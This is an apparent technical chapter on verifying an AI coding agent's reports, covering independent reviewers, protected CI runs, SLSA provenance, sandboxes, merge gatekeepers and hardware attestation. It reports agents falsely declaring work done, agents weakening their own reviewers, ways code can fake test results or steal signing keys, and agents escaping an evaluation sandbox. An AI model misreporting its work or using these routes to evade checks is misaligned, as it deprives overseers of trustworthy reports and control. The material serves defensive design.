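A second model can read the code, run commands and disagree with the first. Whether it adds authority depends on what it can see and what the first agent can change. Koch's five levels of independence, labelled I0 to I4, help separate these two factors. They might apply to the refund fix as follows.

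| Level | Who checks the fix | What this adds |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | The coding agent, later in the same session | It may notice a slip |
| I1 | A model in a fresh session | It does not start from the agent's earlier reasoning |
| I2 | A separate verifier, using refund tests that the coding agent cannot edit | The agent cannot adjust the tests to suit its code |
| I3 | A service with its own authenticated identity, which cannot modify the fix, the rules or the criteria | The verdict comes from a known party that cannot alter what it judges |
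| I4 | A separate qualified team or organisation, such as an outside payments auditor | The people checking do not belong to the team that wants the release |

The shop reaches I1 by opening a new session with another model. I2 also requires someone to protect the tests, and I3 requires someone to set up identities and permissions. Koch's description of I3 does not rule out a model in that role, but the permissions would have to keep it separate.

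*Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from an experiment with one of Microsoft's Phi models. The model reviewed its own plan and correctly listed everything it had to do, but then accepted its own unsupported claim that it had finished. The paper argues that a verifier needs four things: a fixed statement of what evidence is required, access to external proof or proof from tools, a permanent record of failed attempts, and the power to stop the task from closing.

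Even a separate verifier can repeat the first agent's mistake. In the made-up example, suppose a second model approves 98% of correct changes and 30% of incorrect ones. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first agent's, its approval raises the finance team's belief from 79% to about 93%. If it instead approves whatever the report describes as done, belief stays at 79%, however many such reviewers the shop adds. Real reviewers will usually fall between these cases.

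In an example from Jarmak, a new agent resumed an interrupted task and found a to-do list with almost every step ticked off, but no changes in the project folder. It ticked off the remaining steps and declared the task complete without modifying anything. The agent's declaration agreed with the list, but that agreement added no evidence because both came from the same failed attempt.

Redwood Research describes reviewers that were convinced by another agent's write-up, occasionally even when their instructions named the exact type of cheating to look for. When an agent started its own reviewer, its instructions sometimes led to a softer review. Reviewers told not to trust existing descriptions did give a reasonable picture of straightforward work. The shop should therefore start the reviewer itself and have it check the code rather than the report.

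Some newer designs give self-reports no authority. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) includes instructions for a model judge to treat "8 tests passing" as unverified until it has checked the claim, and to give no weight to a statement that an expert has already approved the work. *Task-State Governance* (2026) forbids agents that operate programs through the screen from certifying their own completion. A separate verifier must find visible evidence in fresh screenshots that the agent made the change. Otherwise an agent could take credit for a setting that was correct before it started.

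Bhardwaj and colleagues show how to add a model's judgement without weakening an existing check. Let G be a fixed gate, such as a protected test suite, and J a model judge, and accept the work only if both pass it. Every defective change that gets through must then have passed G, so

P(G and J pass | defective) ≤ P(G passes | defective).

The judge can reject good work, but it cannot let through anything the gate would stop, so an attacker who fools the judge with hostile text still has to get past the gate.

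Their guarantee concerns who can write to what, and they say it does not make mistakes independent. If one model wrote both the refund function and the tests, both could contain the same mistake about discounts. The faulty function would then pass the tests, even though the coding agent could not alter them.

### When the stakes are low

The shop can accept the agent's report that it fixed a typo on an internal help page, and correct the page later if the report was wrong. Koch's scheme allows this because it sets the minimum level of independence for each claim according to the risk. The shop could accept an I0 check for the help page and require I3 for the claim "deployed".

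In the made-up example, about 21 of every 100 changes the agent calls done are wrong, and the outside check would catch about 20 of them. As a rough guide, checking is therefore worthwhile when a wrong acceptance costs more than about five times as much as a check, ignoring the one or two correct changes the check would reject. The typo may not be worth opening the page to check, but a single day of wrong refunds could cost far more than any check.

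A team that skips checking an agent's report accepts the risk that the report is wrong, which is often sensible. But skipping the check gives the report no authority, and this matters if someone reuses it later. A "tests pass" note may be harmless while only the developer reads it. If a release script later treats the same note as permission to deploy, an error could do more harm, but the evidence is no better. The team should also set the risk level itself, because an agent that can label its own work low-risk can choose how much checking it gets.

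### Reports as leads

A negative report from an agent deserves more weight than a positive one, as with the self-checks that Luo and colleagues measured. In the made-up example, the agent fails to say "done" for 14 of the 700 correct changes and 120 of the 300 incorrect ones, so a missing "done" lowers the chance that the change is correct from 70% to about 10%.

Agents will often admit to unfinished work if someone asks. A Redwood Research author found that when Claude models had claimed to be finished and were then asked whether they had completed the full instructions, they would typically say right away that they hadn't. Asking takes almost no effort, and a "no" gives the developer a reason to keep the task open, but a "yes" is only another self-report.

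A gate can use this difference by stopping work when an agent reports a failure but never advancing it because an agent reports a success. Similarly, under Koch's rules for evidence, one failing result blocks a claim even when another result supports it. An agent that wrongly reports a failure can still delay the work, so someone has to be able to clear the block after checking.

Reports are also more useful when they describe what the agent observed. The agent that tested a plugin against a stand-in, for example, promised that the plugin would start normally. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent could instead have written, "Standalone initialization with a mock client completed in 19 ms." The developer would then have known that nobody had yet tried the plugin in the real application. Yang and colleagues also recommend that an agent's progress notes separate established results, with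 their evidence, from pending checks.

For the refund fix, the agent might report the deployment number that the release command returned and say that it has not confirmed which version is running. The finance team's script can look up that number on the cloud platform and compare the commit there with 7c3e9a1. If the agent gave the wrong number, the lookup will find no such deployment or a different commit, and refunds will stay paused.

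## Running the checks where the agent cannot interfere

The finance team's script can look up a deployment because the cloud platform keeps a record of it, but a test result exists only if somebody runs the tests. If the coding agent runs them, it can also write the log. *Protected execution* means running a build, test or action in an environment that the delivery agent cannot alter. The shop's CI service is the obvious place to check the claim "tests pass", but a CI run is protected only if the agent cannot influence the steps that determine its result.

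### One test run, step by step

The CI service first starts a fresh environment, usually a virtual machine that it deletes after the run. If the agent could prepare this machine, or if an earlier job had left a program on it, the usual test command might run a different program that prints a list of passes.

The service then fetches commit 7c3e9a1 from the code host. Because the identifier is a digest, the service can confirm that it received that state of the project. If it copied the agent's working folder instead, it might test edits that the agent never committed. Fetching the latest version of the branch is also risky, since the agent can push another commit after the tests pass.

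The service also needs the tests and the configuration, which includes the command that starts the tests. An agent that can edit these can delete the refund test, mark it as skipped, or substitute a command that always succeeds. The shop can keep its required tests in a separate repository that the agent cannot write to, or have the service restore them from the main branch before each run. A bug fix should also come with a new test, and the agent wrote one for the refund function. The service can run that test too, as long as it doesn't replace any of the protected tests.

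Running the tests is the hardest step to protect because the agent wrote the refund function being tested. A test program usually loads the function it tests into its own process, where the agent's code can alter the test framework or end the process early with the exit code that means success. The shop can prevent this by running the tests and the refund program under separate accounts. The test program sends the refund program a discounted order and compares the returned amount with the expected refund. The agent's code can still return a wrong amount, but it cannot alter the comparison.

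Finally, the service's own software, running outside the test environment, should record which commit it fetched, which commands it started and how the job ended. If the job uploads its own results file, the agent's code may have written that file. Even when the service keeps the record, the agent's code could have set the exit code in ordinary single-process tests. An ordinary CI run is therefore strong evidence when the risk is that the agent overstates what it has done, which seems to be the common case, and weaker evidence when the agent might attack the test process.

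### Who writes the record

Software publishers had a similar problem before coding agents existed, because an attacker who controls the machine that builds a popular package can add malicious code to the package. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for judging how much to trust a record of a build. This record, which SLSA calls *provenance*, is an attestation that identifies the output by its digest and describes which platform built it, how, and from which inputs.

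The standard divides a build platform in two. The *tenant* is an untrusted user who chooses what to build and defines the build steps. The *control plane* prepares the environment, starts the build and produces the provenance, and the tenant must have no control over it. Everything that happens inside the build environment is on the tenant's side, and so is the shop's coding agent, because the agent's code runs there. Version 1.2 defines four build levels.

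| Level | Requirement | What it takes to forge the provenance |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | There may be no provenance to forge |
| L1 | Provenance exists, possibly unsigned and incomplete | Almost nothing |
| L2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance | A deliberate attack, though perhaps an easy one |
| L3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Exploiting a vulnerability, which SLSA considers beyond most adversaries |

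At SLSA L2, the control plane must generate the provenance, and the platform must have some protection against tampering by tenants. SLSA sets no minimum strength for that protection. At L3, the signing key must be in a secure store that the environment running the build steps cannot reach, and the control plane must generate or verify every provenance field.

Suppose a platform ignored this rule and put the key in a file on the build machine. The refund code runs on that machine during the tests, so it could copy the key. The agent could later sign provenance for a build that never happened, and anyone who checked the signature would find it valid.

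SLSA makes an exception for the names and digests of the output files, which the tenant may supply. This gives an attacker little extra ability, because a tenant can already make a build output any file by copying it from the inputs. The provenance would still correctly identify the platform and the inputs.

L3 also requires the platform to isolate builds from each other. Each build must get a new environment, and builds that run at the same time must not be able to affect each other. These rules apply even within one project, so an agent's experimental build must not be able to influence the release build.

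A high SLSA level is little evidence that the software is good. Provenance could establish that the platform built the shop's release from 7c3e9a1, but it need not include anything about tests. L3 doesn't stop a producer from defining a careless build. A build may also send work to a *self-hosted runner*, a machine that the team supplies and that sits outside the platform's trust boundary. If the platform alone writes the provenance, SLSA places no requirements on that runner. The shop could then have sound provenance for a job that ran on the same computer as its coding agent.

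SLSA counts all the hardware, software, people and organisations that can influence a build as part of the platform, so its administrators are in the trusted computing base. One way to depend less on them is to repeat the build on a second platform and check that both produce identical files. This helps only if the platforms are independent, because a vulnerability in shared pipeline software could compromise both. Some processors can also protect a running program from the machine's operator.

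### When a coding agent triggers the workflow

On GitHub, a team describes its CI jobs in *workflow files* stored alongside the code. The jobs run on a service called GitHub Actions and often have access to secrets, such as a password for publishing a release. A coding agent that can start these jobs or edit the files might therefore gain more power than the team meant to give it.

When Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, pushes a change, GitHub Actions treats it like an outside contributor to an open-source project, and no workflow runs until a person approves the run. In March 2026, GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced a setting that removes this step, because waiting for approval delays the agent's test results. GitHub warns that without approval, unreviewed code from Copilot may gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets.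 It also advises people approving runs to check changes to workflow files especially carefully.

Until June 2026, pull requests from GitHub Actions' own bot could not start CI, and people could accidentally merge them untested, according to GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026). CI now runs on these pull requests once a user with write access approves it. A gate should therefore require a passing run on the exact commit, because a gate that looks only for failures will let untested changes through.

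GitHub Actions has traditionally used the version of a workflow file in the commit that triggered the run, so an attacker with access to the repository could edit the file to run malicious code (GitHub, 2026). In June 2026, GitHub began a public preview of central rules for who may start workflows and which events may trigger them. With these rules, an administrator can let an agent write code without letting it start CI. But the rules do not check the contents of workflow files, so a permitted person could still start a run that uses the agent's edited version.

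The `pull_request_target` trigger fixes one weakness but can create another. It runs the workflow in the context of the repository that receives the change, so the proposer can't substitute a different workflow file. But the workflow can also use that repository's secrets, and if it executes the proposed code, that code can steal them. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announced a default block on this trigger in public repositories, which administrators can override. The block doesn't apply to private repositories, and the shop's repository is probably private.

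Agents now also work inside CI services. *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) describes a tool that GitHub released for general use on 28 October. Developers write instructions in ordinary English, and a coding agent carries them out in GitHub Actions. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) reports that the agent has read-only access by default and that separate jobs with limited permissions make any changes. These protections don't cover custom jobs or workflows that give the agent direct write permission. GitLab also runs other companies' agents on its CI machines. Under the setup instructions in its *External agents* documentation, the team supplies an access token for the agent's account as a CI variable.

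The fact that a check ran in CI therefore no longer means that the agent ran somewhere else. The finance team needs to know which job produced the result, whose code ran in that job and what the job could write to.

Shared caches are an easily overlooked risk. CI services keep downloaded libraries and compiled files between jobs to save time. If the agent's job can put a modified test library in the cache, a later job may load it, even in a fresh environment. SLSA rules this out at L3 by requiring that a build give the same output with or without the cache. GitHub now gives workflows read-only access to the main branch's cache if people without write permission can trigger them, but that limit doesn't by itself cover an agent that has write permission. The shop could also run its release tests without a cache, though they would take longer.

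### Isolating the agent itself

Even when the test run is protected, an agent can still misuse the network or a password while it works. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source system that runs each agent job in a small virtual machine and signs a record of what passes in or out. It uses the signing tool from Ghosh's earlier study of cheating on impossible tasks, and Ghosh is again evaluating their own software. The design has three trust domains.

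| Domain | What runs there | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The program that manages the virtual machines, the network proxy, the real secrets and the user's copy of the project | Trusted |
| Guest | The agent, everything it starts and Tracekit Box's own helper program | Untrusted, and assumed hostile |
| Signer | The service that checks requests against a policy and signs the record, with its key | Trusted, and out of the agent's reach |

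The virtual machine has no network card and connects to the outside only through a few channels that the host controls, which Ghosh calls doors. If the agent tries to reach a website that is not on an approved list, the connection waits up to two minutes for a person on the host to allow it. The agent never receives real passwords, only placeholders. The host substitutes the real value only in one part of a request to a specific site.

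The agent's edits come back as a patch, a file that lists the changes. The signer must allow every file in the patch before the host writes any of them to the project. Changes to workflow files also need explicit permission from the user.

As long as the agent cannot reach the signer, Ghosh promises that:

- the signer approves every command that someone starts from the host before it runs, and either its outcome enters the record or the record counts it as missing;
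- no outbound connection opens without a prior decision;
- a protected secret goes only to the sites and the request field assigned to it;
- nothing reaches the user's copy of the project without the signer's permission;
- anyone can detect later changes to the record.

If the signer stops responding, no further command or connection goes ahead.

All 13 end-to-end checks passed on real hardware. One confirmed that the virtual machine had no network interface, and another confirmed that the host blocked a secret in the wrong part of a request. Automated testing with malformed input found nine faults, all now fixed. The most serious could have let a real secret go to another site while the record listed only the permitted site. A signed record can therefore be false if the software that passes data to the signer has a bug.

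The record also has gaps by design. It covers only what passes through the system's monitored interfaces, so if an agent runs a script containing a hundred commands, the record has one entry for the script, plus entries for anything those commands did through the interfaces. The system limits which sites an agent can contact but mostly doesn't limit what it sends them, and some permitted sites can pass data on to others.

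These limits matter for the claim that tests pass. If the shop runs its tests in the agent's own virtual machine, the exit code comes from the untrusted helper program inside, so the signer would sign a result that the agent could have influenced. A sound arrangement uses that virtual machine for the agent's work and a separate protected run for the tests.

Ghosh's example workflow for GitHub similarly splits the work into three jobs. The first runs the agent in a sandbox and holds the key for calling its language model. The second runs the agent's finished code and has no secrets, so a malicious refund function could disrupt that job but couldn't find a password there. The third has permission to write to the repository but runs no code from it.

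How far an outsider can trust the record depends on where the signer runs. In every run Ghosh reports, the signer ran under the same user account as the program managing the boxes, so any other process of that user could have forged entries. If the signer had a separate account, the machine's administrator could still forge them. A witness on another machine could detect whether someone rewrote the record after the witness countersigned it. In GitHub Actions, the job itself could forge the record.

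The first version also does not use an extra layer of confinement that its virtual machine software offers. Nobody has yet put a capable agent in an isolated environment and instructed it to escape. Isolation has failed in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly isolated evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### A gatekeeper that controls merging

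*TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler boundary made from ordinary Linux user accounts. AI agents wrote proofs that designs for distributed systems follow certain rules, such as that two computers never both become leader. One agent, the prover, wrote each proof, and a second agent reviewed it. A program called Verus checked the proofs, and a set of scripts called the gatekeeper controlled the main branch.

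Developers often give such an agent administrator rights on its machine, which would let it merge a bad proof directly. Strelbytska and colleagues instead gave the prover, the reviewer and the gatekeeper separate accounts without those rights. Only the gatekeeper can write to the official repository. The prover may run only eight fixed commands as the gatekeeper, such as those for requesting a review, pushing to a development branch or requesting a merge.

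When the prover requests a merge, the gatekeeper's scripts check that the exact commit passed the mechanical tests, that the reviewer accepted it, and that it was never rejected. If so, the scripts move the main branch themselves. The gatekeeper records every check, review and merge in a signed, append-only log, and each entry contains a digest of the one before. The prover can read the log but cannot write to it or read the signing key.

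The mechanical tests go beyond running Verus, because Verus lets an author state a fact without proving it. This is useful for facts about hardware, but a prover could assume what it was supposed to prove, and Verus would still report no errors. The gatekeeper therefore also compares the submission with the original task, to confirm that the prover has not changed the problem, and rejects any new statement that makes Verus accept something unproved. For the shop, the equivalent would be to check that the agent has not weakened the refund tests or added an instruction to skip them.

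The reviewer is still a language model and can make mistakes, but the prover cannot write the reviewer's verdict. In one run, the prover claimed that a property was false and listed ten steps that supposedly violated it. The reviewer traced the steps, found that the first was impossible, and rejected the claim. The prover then proved the property. However, the property held only because no computer in that flawed design could ever become leader, so even a correctly checked result can establish less than it appears to.

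Separate accounts are easy to set up, but all three share one operating system. If the prover found a flaw that gave it administrator rights, it could read the key, rewrite the log and merge any change. A virtual machine adds another barrier, and putting the gatekeeper on a different machine adds more protection.

### When only one service can act

Unlike an ordinary activity log, the gatekeeper's log can be complete, because no other account can merge. If a merge does not appear there, it didn't happen. The same reasoning applies to Ghosh's doors, which are the only exits from the virtual machine. The arrangement depends on *exclusive credentials*, meaning that only one service holds the passwords or keys that permit an action.

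Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, state the conditions for this kind of completeness. In their design, the language model only proposes actions. A gateway decides whether the rules permit each one, an *effector* carries it out, and a recorder keeps a signed log. They prove that every lasting change has an earlier entry in the log if four conditions hold:

1. Only the effector's credentials can make a lasting change within the system's declared boundary.
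2. Before each change, the effector sends an entry to the recorder and waits for a signed acknowledgement.
3. No other credentials can make such a change.
4. The recorder's signing key remains uncompromised.

The result follows because the first and third conditions allow only the effector to make changes, the second requires it to have an acknowledgement first, and the fourth prevents anyone from forging that acknowledgement.

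Suppose the shop gives its cloud credentials only to a release service, and the agent has to ask that service to deploy. If the service's log has no entry for 7c3e9a1, the finance team can conclude that nobody deployed it. An entry doesn't prove that the deployment succeeded, because the service writes it before acting. The service could then crash before the release starts, or the release could fail. The team still has to check the cloud platform to learn the outcome.

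Rhodes and Kang also bound the chance that an attacker gets a false history past their validator, which checks the finished log against the rules. In simplified form, the bound is

P(false history accepted) ≤ ε_crypto + ε_trace + ε_dep + ε_clock.

The first term is the chance of a forged signature or of two different records having the same digest, which is negligible with sound cryptography. The second is the chance that a change escapes the log. The third is the chance that an action depended on an undeclared input, and the fourth is the chance that the recorder's clock runs backwards. The bound also assumes that there is one logical gateway and that the gateway's and recorder's keys stay safe.

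The last three terms depend on how well a team runs its systems, and better cryptography would not reduce them. If a developer left an administrator's cloud password on the computer where the agent works, the third condition fails. The agent could then deploy directly, and the release service's log would be missing that deployment even though every signature in the log was valid. The mathematics makes this dependence explicit, but the shop cannot use it to work out how large ε_trace is.

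Rhodes and Kang tested the validator by altering logs and inserting actions that had bypassed the gateway, with 10,000 trials for each kind of attack. The validator rejected every one. They note that this result was guaranteed because the attacks broke exactly the rules the validator checks, and that they did not test attacks using stolen signing keys.

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, apply the same idea to cloud infrastructure. The agent has no standing credentials, and the infrastructure accepts changes only from a broker. Before acting, the broker checks a signed certificate for the specific change, confirms that nobody has revoked it and checks that the system has not changed too much since approval. The trusted part is fairly large and includes the broker, the service that issues certificates, the policy engine, the log, the revocation controller and the signing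 keys. The component that gathers evidence is outside it, and He and Yu acknowledge that a compromised but authorised source could still supply signed false evidence.

The extra steps take little time. In Rhodes and Kang's prototype, which ran on a single machine, the steps added about 2.7 milliseconds per execution. This raised the time for the smallest task from 4.1 to 6.8 milliseconds but added only 4.4% to the time for a batch of 50 parallel tasks. Finding and revoking every other credential that can deploy would probably take the shop far more work, and it would have to repeat the search whenever a new tool or employee received access.

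## Proving what ran when the machine's operator is not trusted

A protected test run still requires trusting whoever administers the machine. Suppose the shop had instead bought the refund fix from an outside contractor, whose servers run both the coding agent and the tests. The contractor can keep the agent off the test machine and sign each result with a key the agent never sees. This protects the shop if the agent overstates its work, but not if the contractor wants payment for a failed fix, because the contractor's administrators can change the tests, the results or the signing software.

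*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) describes the same problem with the signed logs that agent systems keep. Modified software can produce a log in which every entry has a valid signature. A contractor could advertise an audited model, run a cheaper one, and produce a log with no visible fault.

### Remote attestation, step by step

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a processor feature that protects a program from the machine's owner. The processor encrypts the program's memory and blocks access by everything outside the program, including the operating system and the *hypervisor* (the software that runs virtual machines). Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is then called a *confidential virtual machine*. Intel's older SGX protects a smaller region of memory.

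Shielding alone would not help the shop, because the contractor could run a dishonest test program in the TEE or falsely claim to use a TEE. *Remote attestation* lets someone check from a distance which program a genuine TEE loaded. The IETF's RFC 9334 names the roles in this procedure.

| Role | Definition | In the contractor example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The contractor's machine |
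| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to produce sound evidence | The processor's manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements to expect from an acceptable machine | Whoever publishes the test program |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence using those values and endorsements | A script on the shop's own computer |
| Relying party | Uses the verifier's result to make a decision | The finance team |

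For the claim "tests pass", the procedure could run as follows, with H again standing for a digest function.

1. The shop gets the source code of the test program, builds it and computes the measurement m that the processor should report. The build must give identical bytes every time, or the comparison in step 6 will fail.
2. The contractor starts the test program in a TEE, and the processor computes m from the code it loads. Some hardware measures a series of components by updating a register p, so that p_new = H(p_old, H(component)). Changing, omitting or reordering a component gives a different final value.
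3. The shop sends a *nonce*, a random number n that it has never used before.
4. The test program fetches commit 7c3e9a1, runs the tests and gets a result r. It then computes d = H(x, r, n), where x identifies the commit and the tests.
5. The processor signs m and d together, using a key that the contractor cannot read. A chain of certificates links this key to the manufacturer.
6. The verifier checks the signature and the certificates, compares m with the expected value, and recomputes d from x, r and n.

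A contractor who substitutes a dishonest test program changes m. Resending yesterday's report fails because its nonce is wrong, and editing the result afterwards fails because it no longer matches d. The published program always puts its own result into d, so a report with the right m and d must describe a result r that this program produced. If the program let other software choose d, the report would no longer link r to the measured code.

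The IETF points out that the nonce shows only that the signing happened after the challenge. The measurement itself could date from when the program started, perhaps weeks earlier.

Sokolov tried this kind of binding on an emulated TPM, a security chip that stores measurements and signs them. The verifier accepted a good report and detected a changed model measurement, an old report sent in answer to a new nonce, and a forged outcome attached to a genuine report. The trial shows that the protocol works, but it does not test the security of real hardware, because the chip was emulated and the model measurement was a stand-in.

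Sokolov also notes that many deployments do not measure the model at all. Where they do, the evidence links one output to one machine state, but a third party usually can't confirm that link by rerunning the model, because language models generate text partly at random.

### Proving that a safety filter ran

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used attestation to check the common claim that every reply from an online agent service passes through a particular *guardrail*, a filter that checks an agent's inputs, actions or replies. In their threat model, the developer may skip the guardrail or run an altered version, through negligence or malice. Users cannot inspect the service, and the developer wants to keep the agent's instructions private.

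The design puts the guardrail in a public wrapper program that handles everything entering or leaving the agent. The TEE measures the wrapper before the private agent loads as secret input, so the measurement covers the guardrail without revealing the agent. The wrapper also runs the agent's only connection to a language model and applies the guardrail there. For each reply, the wrapper can obtain a signed report containing the measurement and a digest of the question and reply.

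The implementation is for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Its two guardrails are Llama Guard 3, which classifies messages as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which checks factual claims with web searches.

| Step | Ordinary machine | TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check by Llama Guard 3 | 421 ms | 547 ms | 29.7% |
| Writing the reply, safety questions | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38.0% |
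| Fact check by Loki | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 27.8% |
| Writing the reply, factual questions | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 24.8% |

Producing a report took another 98 ms, and checking one took 5 ms. Individual timings varied widely, so the percentages are rough. The TEE also needed a larger machine, because all the guardrail's software has to stay in memory. That machine cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, 18.5 times as much but still only about $140 a month.

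Jin and colleagues simulated tampering by changing the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the report in 100 and the reply in another 100. Verification correctly failed every time. These results confirm that the software makes the right comparisons, but a real attacker would probably look for a weakness elsewhere.

They are frank about where those weaknesses are:

- The guardrail makes mistakes. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of unsafe content, and 59% of its alarms were correct.
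- A malicious developer can study the public guardrail and design an agent that gets harmful replies past it.
- A flaw in the wrapper could let the private agent run commands inside the TEE and bypass the guardrail. Accepting only written instructions from the developer, and no executable code, would reduce this risk.
- Users still have to trust Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys.
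- Users also have to decide whether to trust outside services. Llama Guard 3 itself ran on one, so the report covers the code that called it but not the model that answered.

For these reasons, they warn developers against advertising the result as proof of safety. Their Telegram demonstration has a further gap. Its digest covers the reply but not the question, so a developer could in principle attach an attested "No" to a different question.

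The contractor could use the same design with a test program in place of the guardrail, and keep its coding agent private. The third weakness would then matter more, because a test program has to execute the code the agent wrote. That code would need its own process and account inside the TEE, as it does in an ordinary protected run.

### Protecting the whole agent

Omega, the system presented in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025), also protects the agent and its language model. Its design assumes that the attacker controls the cloud provider's hypervisor, operating systems, network and storage. The trusted computing base therefore consists of the hardware and Omega's own software, and excludes the provider that Jin and colleagues had to trust.

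Giving each agent its own confidential virtual machine would be slow, because one takes about 18 seconds to start, and a server can hold only about 500. Omega puts many agents into a single machine and divides the software into three privilege levels:

- At the top, a small monitor measures the other software as it loads.
- In the middle, Omega's platform starts the agents, controls their access to the network and storage, and checks each tool call against the user's rules.
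- At the bottom are the agents and the language model, each in its own isolated space.

The agents cannot reach the code that enforces the rules. Language models mostly run on graphics processors, and an ordinary confidential virtual machine does not protect a graphics processor's memory. Omega therefore uses an NVIDIA H100, which has its own attestation, and encrypts the data that passes to and from it.

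Omega stores the slow measurements and reuses them, because repeating them for each request would take too long. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, while the input and output together took about 0.2 seconds. For each request, Omega measures the input, the user's rules and the result, and combines these with the stored values and the user's nonce in a signed report.

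Bodea and colleagues used Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols, to prove that if a user successfully verifies a result, a genuine Omega system computed it for that user's request with the required agent, model and rules. The proof holds even if an attacker reads and alters all network traffic, but it assumes that the hardware's attestation works.

On a set of web tasks, each agent turn took 7% longer with Omega than with ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than with containers, a lighter form of isolation. These figures exclude the time spent computing measurements. Omega was 5% to 20% faster per turn than running each agent in its own confidential virtual machine.

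In tests with planted malicious instructions, attacks succeeded about 98% of the time without Omega's rules on tool calls and never with them, although in one of the five attack categories the rule was to ask the user for confirmation. Blocking an attack did not always lead to the correct tool call. The best of three models made the correct call in 99% of normal cases, 71% of cases with malicious instructions, and 81% of cases with both malicious instructions and Omega's rules.

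The prototype did not yet have the hardware separation between privilege levels, an important part of the design, and the tests also ran without the measured startup. Bodea and colleagues estimate that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to response times. That may well be right, but nobody had yet tested whether the separation would keep a hostile agent away from the software that supervises it. They also exclude physical attacks and *side channels*, which reveal secrets through effects such as timing.

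### A faithful run of the wrong program

If the contractor ran its coding agent on Omega, the finance team could verify that a particular model, under particular rules, received the bug report and returned a particular fix. The refunds could still be wrong, because a model that handles discounts incorrectly will write a faulty refund function even on genuine hardware, and the attestation report will still be valid. An attested test program would also miss the error if its tests never included a discounted order.

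A measurement identifies the code that ran but doesn't show whether that code does what it should, so someone has to decide which measurements are acceptable. If the contractor supplies both the test program and its expected measurement, a match shows only that the contractor ran the program it chose. The shop, or someone it trusts, has to read the source code and confirm that it builds to the same measurement. Most customers will not do this themselves. Jin and colleagues expect users to rely on guardrails that a wider community has examined, so the decision still depends on other people's judgement.

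The measured program can also go wrong after it starts. If an attacker exploits a bug to take control of it, the launch measurement stays the same. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes AEGIS, a system that also attests to what an agent does. It checks the agent's observed actions against limits derived from the authorised job. For the refund fix, the limits might allow edits to the payment code and forbid changes to the release settings. This check would reveal an agent that broke the limits, but not one that stayed within them and wrote a bad fix.

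Attestation also covers only what happens inside the TEE. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) promotes cMCP, an open-source gateway between an agent and its tools. Inside a TEE, cMCP checks every tool call against a policy and produces signed records of the decisions. These records do not currently cover the tool's response, so a record of a permitted call to the deployment tool would not show that the new version was running.

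### Which guarantees have failed

Since 2025, researchers have broken several of the hardware guarantees that these systems depend on. The access each attack needs matters because the relying party does not trust the machine's operator.

Some attacks needed only software control of the host, which the contractor's administrators would have on their own servers. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that StackWarp let an administrator run malicious code inside confidential virtual machines, breaking their integrity. AMD had released microcode updates in July and October 2025, before the researchers published in January 2026.

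The Fabricked attack, published in April 2026, also broke attestation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, a malicious host could read and change protected memory and forge reports, making an altered program pass as a trusted one. AMD fixed the flaw in firmware. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists the minimum firmware version that an attestation should show for each affected server processor. A verifier that ignores the version could accept a report from a machine that is still vulnerable. In September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) described another software-only attack on SEV-SNP that can forge valid reports.

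A paper on an attack called TDXRay claimed that a malicious host could infer sensitive data from a confidential virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX. In *TDXRay* (2026), Intel responds that developers can prevent this by following its guidance on side channels. Such a leak could expose the contractor's private agent, but would not by itself falsify a test result.

Other attacks required physical access, and the manufacturers mostly declined to treat them as flaws. WireTap and Battering RAM could both expose SGX's attestation keys. Intel said it had never promised that its memory encryption would protect against such attacks, and it did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard identifier for a security vulnerability. TEE.fail also affected newer systems, and Siddique notes that it extracted attestation keys from fully patched machines with equipment costing less than $1,000. Intel did not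 change its position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation.

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes an attack that requires software control of the server, brief physical access and a device costing under $200. On TDX, the researchers could read and change protected memory and overwrite the launch measurement, so an attacker's virtual machine could pass as a trusted one. The attack had a more limited effect on AMD's processors. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* adds that a simple software patch is not feasible and that both companies consider the attack outside their threat models. Manufacturers do sometimes fix attacks they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV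 Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, for example, offers fixes for a different physical attack.

A report signed with a stolen key can pass all the checks in step 6 unless the verifier also uses a current list of revoked keys. Intel updated its revocation lists after the TEE.fail researchers built a bot that produced fake attestations with a genuine key. The sample verification tool supplied with the bot still accepts the fakes because it uses an old copy of the list.

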